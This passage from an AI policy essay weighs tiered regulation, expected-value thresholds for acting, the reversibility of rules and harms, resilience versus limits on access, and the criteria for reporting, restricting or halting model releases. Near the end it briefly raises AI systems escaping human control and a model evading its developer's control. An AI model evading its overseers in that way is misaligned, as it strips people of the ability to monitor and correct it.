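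The best objection is that a measure can be available without being effective. A company may write a vague plan or run a faulty test, and accurately describing a model that could attack a hospital does not make the hospital safer. Casper and colleagues rely partly on the courts to solve this. They would let a judge compare a developer's records with those of its competitors, so a company with unusually poor precautions would risk losing a lawsuit. That risk gives developers a reason to improve before anything goes wrong, although it will deter a company less if the harm is hard to trace to its model.

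Tiers spare most companies the paperwork of reports and audits, so the claim that they keep the burden of regulation low is convincing for those requirements. The claim is weak for limits on release, because the few models in the top tier are also the ones that many people most want to use. If a regulator keeps a useful model off the market for six months, hospitals, programmers and researchers all lose something, however few developers the law covers.

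Some developers also fear that information collected under a mild rule will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, and that lawmakers in a democracy should not avoid evidence. This is a good answer to the fear of disclosure itself, but it is less reassuring to a company that expects officials to misread its reports.

### How likely the harm has to be

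A simple calculation shows how the cost of acting affects the decision. Let p be the probability of a disaster that causes a loss of 100 if the government waits. If it acts, it pays a cost c and reduces the loss to 10. Acting is better when:

100p > c + 10p

p > c/90

The government should act if the probability is above 2.2% when the cost of acting is 2, but only if it is above 22% when the cost is 20. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how people who agree about the danger can disagree about what to do because they estimate the cost differently.

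A low-cost rule may still not be worth adopting if it does little to reduce the loss. For example, a reporting duty might cost 2 but reduce the loss only from 100 to 90. Acting is then better only if the probability of the loss, p, is above 20% (100p > 2 + 90p), almost as high as the threshold for the effective measure that costs 20. This is the best argument that transparency alone is too little. Supporters of transparency rules can reply that the calculation leaves out how reports help officials choose better measures later.

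Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of reasoning in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that nobody has a precise model of an AI catastrophe, or records comparable to the millions of past car accidents that insurers use to estimate the chance of another. Estimates of p therefore depend on personal judgement and often differ by a factor of ten or more. The costs and benefits of a policy are uncertain too.

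They are right that the formula does not give a legislature the value of p, but it can still show which disagreements matter. If an effective rule costs 2, people who put the risk at 5% and people who put it at 50% should both support it. If it costs 20, they should disagree about it, and the legislature needs either better evidence or a cheaper rule.

### Whether lawmakers can repeal the rule

The calculation assumes that the government adopts a rule for good. Now spread the cost of 20 evenly over ten years, at 2 a year, and let researchers discover after the first year whether the danger is real. If it is not, and the legislature repeals the rule, the country has wasted only 2. If it is, the country pays the other 18 and still has the remaining loss of 10. Acting now is better when:

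100p > 2 + 28p

p > 2.8%

A legislature may fail to repeal an unnecessary rule, however, and the threshold rises quickly with that risk:

| Chance that lawmakers repeal the rule if the danger is not real | Act now if the probability of disaster exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 13.6% |
| 0% | 22.2% |

All three figures assume that the harm becomes impossible to prevent during the first year, perhaps because someone publishes the weights of a dangerous model. If the government could prevent the harm just as well a year later, waiting would be better in every row, because it would save the first year's cost and the government would adopt the rule only if the danger proved real. The decision therefore depends on the reversibility of both the rule and the harm.

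Economists have studied the same problem in environmental policy. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, explains that lasting damage favours acting early, while policy costs that nobody can recover favour waiting. In his simplest model, a government gradually learns how much harm a pollutant causes, and it can never recover the cost of cutting emissions. It should wait until the expected benefit of acting is γ/(γ − 1) times the cost. If the harm has no upward or downward trend, then:

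γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²)

Here r is the yearly discount rate, which measures how much less people value a benefit next year than one today, and σ measures how much the harm fluctuates from year to year. If r is 4% and σ is 20%, γ is 2, so the benefit has to be twice the cost. If σ is 40%, it has to be about 3.7 times the cost.

In this model of a pollutant that builds up gradually, greater uncertainty is a reason to wait, although supporters of early AI rules often treat it as a reason to act. A government that waits a year can still prevent most of the later damage from such a pollutant. The pollution model therefore fits the slow growth of AI-assisted fraud better than the publication of a dangerous AI model, which happens in a day. The economist Sims adds that political inflexibility makes policies harder to reverse, and that this and unrecoverable costs together often have a larger effect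 than irreversible damage.

Collingridge's dilemma applies to regulations as well as to technologies, and some AI rules are much harder to undo than others. If lawmakers repeal a duty to write quarterly summaries, companies can stop the next day, but repealing a security or access rule doesn't return the money a company spent on a secure building or the year researchers spent without a useful model. A licensing system may be even harder to remove, because the officials who run it and the companies that already have licences will both want to keep it.

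A sunset clause makes a law expire on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. If the danger proves imaginary, lawmakers don't have to vote to repeal the rule. The FRONTIER Act would use this idea for its emergency orders. But a deadlocked legislature could let a valuable rule expire. A company might also put off expensive security work, hoping the duty would expire before anyone enforced it.

Limits on access lose most of their value when open models catch up, so sunset clauses suit them better than they suit reporting duties. Incident reporting costs little to continue, and the reports become more useful as officials accumulate years of them. For secure buildings, a legislature could set a long initial term and review the required level of protection during it.

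### Adapting before capabilities spread

The most serious alternative to restricting AI is to make society better at withstanding its misuse. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call this resilience and prefer it to nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as licences, bans on open weights and export controls on hardware. They argue that the knowledge needed to train capable models is already widespread and that training keeps getting cheaper, so a government would need ever harsher measures to keep a capability scarce.

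They also think these measures would create new dangers. If most businesses relied on two or three approved models, a flaw in one could expose thousands of companies. If officials relied on keeping capable models scarce, one theft of model weights could leave the public with no defence. Better screening of synthetic DNA orders, by contrast, would hinder terrorists whether they used an open model, a stolen one or a textbook.

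In a 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan draw a warning from the 1990s, when the US government restricted exports of encryption software because it could help criminals hide their communications. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking. Kapoor and Narayanan ask anyone who proposes limits on AI to say where those limits would stop, since each new capability could justify further powers. The encryption case shows that a government can badly underestimate a technology's benefits, though software that keeps messages private differs from a model that can attack a network by itself.

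Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, points out in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the most capable models become more expensive to train over time, while any fixed level of capability becomes cheaper to reproduce. A government can track the few companies at the frontier for years, but it can't keep a given hacking skill from criminals for nearly as long, because a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming computer a couple of years later.

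She calls the period in between an "adaptation buffer", when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. She supports modest delays that lengthen the buffer, but only if governments use the time.

If 10,000 hospital networks were vulnerable and technicians could repair 1,000 a month, a six-month buffer would protect 6,000 of them, and two more months would protect another 2,000. Doubling the number of technicians would protect all 10,000 in five months, without any extra delay. If nobody started the repairs, a year's delay would protect none of them.

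That last case is also a problem for advocates of adaptation. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, which requires money, new laws and cooperation among many agencies. They also accept that restricting access may help in the short run. Toner warns that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly. She limits her argument to misuse by people and is less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

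Adaptation and tiered rules can support each other. Technicians need to know which attacks to expect, and they can learn this from developers' test results and incident reports. *AI as Normal Technology* itself lists transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection among policies that would help whichever view of AI's future proves correct. Its objections are mainly to restrictions on who may build or obtain powerful models.

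### Early rules that fix the wrong measures

Rules can also set categories before anyone knows which ones matter. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a law that treats all uses of AI in insurance as high-risk, even though an insurer may use one system to decide whether to pay a claim and another only to turn scanned forms into text. A law may also make the developer of a general-purpose model responsible for preventing harms that only the business using it can foresee.

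Laws for frontier models have similar problems. Compute thresholds became a less reliable guide to capability once models learned to reason at length. In California's view, the state's list of incidents did not require a report on the Hugging Face breach. Companies that have organised their compliance work around such rules may resist changing them, and officials may mistake completed forms for evidence of safety.

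Casper and colleagues argue that if a compute threshold wrongly includes a harmless model, its developer does a little unnecessary paperwork, which is worth doing so that governments know who is building the most powerful systems. This is a good argument for process rules, but the same mistake in a rule that bans releases could keep a valuable model from millions of people. The argument is also weaker for models that a threshold wrongly leaves out, since officials may assume that any model outside the law is safe.

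Lawmakers can reduce the risk by writing the purpose of a duty into the statute and letting a regulator update the technical details. They could also let developers replace an old test with a new one if the developers can show that it detects the same danger at least as well. Models will keep changing after lawmakers choose a measure, so waiting for a perfect one would not solve the problem.

### Reporting, restricting and halting

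The case for gathering information requires the least demanding assumptions. A legislature has to believe only that severe harm is plausible, that developers know things the public does not, and that officials will use what they learn. It does not have to decide whether AI is more dangerous in biology or in hacking. A reporting duty can be justified even if there is a substantial chance that the fears are wrong, because the reports could help show this and lawmakers could then repeal the duty.

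Restricting access requires evidence about a particular capability. Officials should be able to show that the model helps attackers considerably more than existing tools do, that the restriction will keep many attackers from using it, and that defenders can use the extra time. The 2026 hacking results reasonably support temporary limits on the most capable models. The biology trial does not provide similar evidence about novices, but a much larger potential loss could justify limits even if the probability of harm is lower. A legislature that relies on this reasoning should say so and pay for a new trial with current models.

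Halting a release requires still stronger justification. The expected harm must outweigh everything legitimate users would lose, and milder measures, such as offering the model only to vetted customers, must be inadequate. The halt must also give defenders enough time to do something valuable before another developer publishes an equally dangerous model. These conditions are easiest to meet when the release would publish the weights of a model well ahead of every open-weight model, and hardest to meet for a hosted model that its provider can withdraw.

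An article in Lawfare warns that an arbitrary licensing process with unclear standards is unlikely to make releases safer and may reward companies for good relations with the government. It adds that rules about deployment don't address risks from models that companies use internally. If the danger is that a model will evade its developer's control, officials would need the power to stop the developer from running it at all.
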